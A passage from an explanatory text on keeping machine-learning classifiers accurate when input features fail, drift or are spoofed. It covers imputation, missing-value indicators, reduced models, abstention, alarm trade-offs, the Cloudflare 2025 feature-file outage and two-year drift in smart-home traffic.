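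The site can't observe $z$, so the scheme uses the surviving features to estimate the probability $p$ that $z$ is extreme. It then blends the two sets of weights:

$$w=(1-p)\,w_{\text{optimistic}}+p\,w_{\text{conservative}}$$

In simulations with 1,000 training examples, the blend cut the squared error by 71% when the missing value was extreme and raised it by 30% otherwise. A test on real air-quality data involved predicting nitrogen oxides without the same day's ozone reading. With four weeks of earlier readings as inputs, the blend cut the error by 11.4% on extreme days and raised it by 0.4% on the others.

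These gains may not carry over to classifiers. In the example above, $x/2$ and $x$ always have the same sign, so a two-class classifier with a threshold of zero would give the same label with either one. The blend can change labels only when it changes the relative weights of several features.

### Missing-value indicators

Statisticians use the term "indicator" for a flag that marks a missing value. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) tested indicators on 19 datasets for predicting a quantity. They removed 20% or 50% of the values at random, filled the gaps in four ways and trained three kinds of model on the filled-in data. They scored both the filled-in values and the final predictions by $R^2$, the share of variation explained.

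Filling in missing values more accurately improved the predictions only slightly. Raising the $R^2$ of the filled-in values by 0.1 typically raised the $R^2$ of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, even a 0.3 rise in the $R^2$ of the filled-in values raised that of the predictions by only about 0.0075. Indicators generally improved the predictions, although the values were missing at random, so the indicators contained no information about the answer. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that an indicator lets the model treat a filled-in value differently from a real one.

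Those models trained on data with gaps, so they could learn to make up for a poor fill value. A classifier trained on intact data couldn't learn this, which is probably why better filling helped XGBoost much more in the tests by Erol and colleagues described earlier. An indicator wouldn't help such a classifier either, because the indicator would have been "no" throughout training and the classifier wouldn't have learned how to respond to a "yes". A builder who wants to use indicators has to include simulated faults in the training data.

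An indicator can also mislead if the cause of the blanks changes, as in the earlier example of the broken scroll logger. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, call this change "missingness shift". A builder can avoid the problem for faults unrelated to the class by simulating them equally often in every class.

### Separate models for the remaining features

The site can also switch to a model trained without the failed feature. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007) compared this approach with two others in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*. They trained decision trees on 15 complete datasets, then removed from the test data the features that each tree used in its top two levels. Filling in the missing values from the other features lowered accuracy by an average of 8.73% of its original value. C4.5, a popular tree program of the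 time, sends such a case down every branch and averages the results, which lowered accuracy by 12.98%. Retraining the trees without the missing features ("reduced models") lowered it by 3.76%.

C4.5's method did badly partly because a tree tends to use only one of two near-duplicate features. If that feature goes missing, the tree can't use the other unless it is retrained without the missing one.

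When Saar-Tsechansky and Provost used logistic regression, reduced models also beat filling on all 15 datasets, but by an average of 2.6 points instead of 5.4. The smaller advantage fits the algebra above, since linear filling comes close to retraining when the classifier is nearly linear. On four business datasets with real missing values, reduced models beat filling by 0.5 to 3.4 points.

In more recent work, Catoire and colleagues simulated five causes of missing values and trained a separate model for each pattern of missing features, using only the training cases with that pattern. These models came close to the best possible predictions in all five simulations, while filling in missing values without indicators did so in only two. However, some patterns have very little data. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026),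 a study of patients' health records, reports 16 patterns with between 1 and 243 patients each. A site with complete training data avoids this problem because it can delete the missing feature's column and train each model on every row.

A complete set of reduced models has one model for each non-empty subset of the features, so $d$ features need $2^d-1$ models, or 1,023 for ten features. Grouping the features by source reduces the number, and six sources need only 63 models. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier retrains in about three seconds, so a site could train 63 like it in a few minutes, or wait for a fault and train only the one it needs.

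Saar-Tsechansky and Provost also tested a compromise that needs fewer models. For each feature, it trains one model that leaves that feature out, and when several features are missing, it averages the models that each leave out one of them. With three features missing, this raised accuracy by 3.3% over a single tree with filled-in values, compared with 5.3% for the full set of reduced models. Part of the 3.3% gain came from averaging several trees, since an ordinary group of trees with filled-in values gained 2.0%.

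### Moving the threshold or declining to answer

A new threshold helps when a fault adds the same amount to every score, as a constant or shifted feature does in a weighted sum. In an earlier example, a new threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 76.0% after a logger began recording zeros. If half the site's visits normally come from program A, the site can set the threshold at the median of recent scores without new labels, though this goes wrong if the mix of visitors has also changed. Noise and spoofing change the order of the scores, so no threshold can undo them.

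The site can also abstain, for example by sending uncertain cases to a person. When timing fails, the concentrated classifier from earlier has four remaining features, which support 76.0% accuracy. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a human review costs 0.1. The classifier should then label a visit only when it is at least 90% confident. In the normal model, it would label 21% of visits and get 94% of those right. The average cost per visit would be 0.09, compared with 0.24 for labeling every visit and 0.10 for sending every visit to a person. Abstaining is therefore only slightly better than not using the classifier at all until timing is repaired.

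Like other uncertainty measures, this gives little protection against a good fake unless the site discards the faked feature before calculating the confidence.

### When an alarm is worth having

An alarm has a cost, because each false alarm makes the site discard a good feature. The concentrated classifier is right 94.3% of the time when timing is intact, 76.0% when the site fills in timing's midpoint and 17.1% when timing comes from the opposite class and nobody notices. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of these spoofs, goes off in 2% of ordinary visits, and is independent of the classifier's errors. Accuracy under the fault is then

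$$0.90\times76.0\%+0.10\times17.1\%=70.1\%$$

and accuracy on ordinary visits is

$$0.98\times94.3\%+0.02\times76.0\%=93.9\%$$

The alarm gains 53 points on spoofed visits and loses 0.4 points on the rest. Overall accuracy depends on how often the fault occurs:

| Visits with spoofed timing | No alarm | Alarm | Never use timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 76.0% |
| 1% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% |
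| 10% | 86.6% | 91.6% | 76.0% |
| 50% | 55.7% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| 90% | 24.8% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

The alarm is the best choice when spoofing affects between about 0.7% and 75% of visits. Below that range, the false alarms cost more than the spoofs. Above it, the site should drop timing altogether. For an alarm that catches a share $d$ of faults and has a false-alarm rate $a$, the lower limit $f$ satisfies

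$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\frac{a\,(\text{intact}-\text{fallback})}{d\,(\text{fallback}-\text{undetected})}$$

Halving the false-alarm rate roughly halves this limit, and milder faults raise it. For example, if the timing feature is replaced by noise of variance 1, the classifier still scores 62.4% without an alarm, so the same alarm helps only when the noise affects more than 2.9% of visits.

A more sensitive alarm can make the classifier less accurate overall. With an alarm that catches 99% of spoofs but also goes off in 20% of ordinary visits, the classifier is 75.4% accurate on spoofed visits and 90.6% accurate on ordinary ones. Its overall accuracy is higher than with the original alarm only if more than 38% of visits are spoofed.

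An alarm can be worth having even if most of its warnings are false. If 1% of visits have spoofed timing, only 31% of the original alarm's warnings are correct. That is acceptable when a warning triggers an automatic fallback for one visit, but staff who have to investigate each warning may start to ignore them.

Real alarms are unlikely to be fully independent of the classifier's errors. An alarm may miss the most convincing fakes, and the classifier will then do worse than 17.1% on the fakes it misses. Many faults also last for a while, and a check that needs 100 visits to detect a fault lasting 1,000 visits will miss the first tenth of the damage.

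### A bad feature file at Cloudflare

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how a faulty input to a classifier caused a major internet outage. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its bot-management system scores every request by how likely it is to be automated. The model reads a file that lists its features, which the system regenerates every five minutes. After a change to database permissions, the query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows, and the list grew from about 60 features to more than 200.

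Cloudflare's traffic-handling software had a limit of 200 features and failed suddenly when a file exceeded it. On the newer system, the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older system kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many legitimate visitors.

The limit on the number of features worked as a range check and caught the bad file, but the system had no safe response. It could have rejected the file and kept using the previous one. Engineers eventually fixed the problem by going back to an earlier file by hand, and traffic was largely back to normal about three hours after the trouble began. Diagnosis was slow partly because only some of the database had changed at first, so good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made the engineers suspect an attack.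 Cloudflare has since said it will check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input.

In the same outage, Cloudflare's email filter degraded gracefully. It temporarily lost a source of reputation data on senders' network addresses and caught less spam, but email was still delivered and Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers.

### Slow drift over two years

Features can also change so slowly that no single day's data looks wrong. Azizi and colleagues trained a random forest on three months of traffic from 21 types of smart-home device, using 22 features such as packet counts, sizes and timing. Its macro-F1 on held-out traffic from the same months was 0.974. They then ran it, without retraining, on the next two years of traffic, which contained 3.38 million connections.

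The average score began to fall around the middle of the first year and partly recovered late in the second, but results varied widely between devices. Recall stayed steady for six types of device, declined for eleven, and fell and then recovered for four. Because performance can recover after a drop, it makes sense to keep the old training data when adding new examples.

To detect the drift, Azizi and colleagues compared each feature of a connection with the training values for the predicted class. They flagged the connection if any feature fell in the rarest 1% of those values. With 22 independent features, this rule would flag about 20% of connections even if nothing had changed. It actually flagged 29% of correctly classified connections in the first six months and 51% over the two years, because the devices' behavior changed in ways that the classifier could still handle. It also flagged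 77% of the misclassified connections.

By the calculation above, an alarm with those two-year rates would be worth using on the website only if more than 17% of visits had spoofed timing. The method also examines one feature at a time, so it misses changes that appear only in the relationships between features. A residual check could catch some of these changes.

Retraining every week on all the new traffic, with correct labels, removed almost all of the decline, but it required labels for about 33,000 connections a week. Labelling only the connections that the detector flagged reduced this work and kept the average macro-F1 at 0.917, but those connections covered only some of the new behaviour. At the end of July 2022, for example, F1 for one smart speaker fell from 0.938 to 0.446 in a week. A week later, it was 0.389, even after retraining on the flagged connections.

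Choosing connections at random worked better. When Azizi and colleagues labelled as many random connections each week as the detector flagged, the average rose to 0.965. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the random method labelled 10% of all traffic and the detector's choices covered only 2.7%. In a more convincing test, each method labelled just 0.1% of traffic, or about 33 connections a week. Random selection averaged 0.897, while choosing the connections with the lowest confidence averaged 0.885.

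Azizi and colleagues recommend using the detector to decide how many connections to label each week, then choosing them at random. This method scored 0.893 with labels for 0.083% of traffic. Labelling a random amount each week, 0.05% on average, scored 0.880. Judging from the two random baselines, labelling 0.083% of traffic without the detector would score about the same as the recommended method, so most of the benefit seems to come from the random labels and little from the detector.
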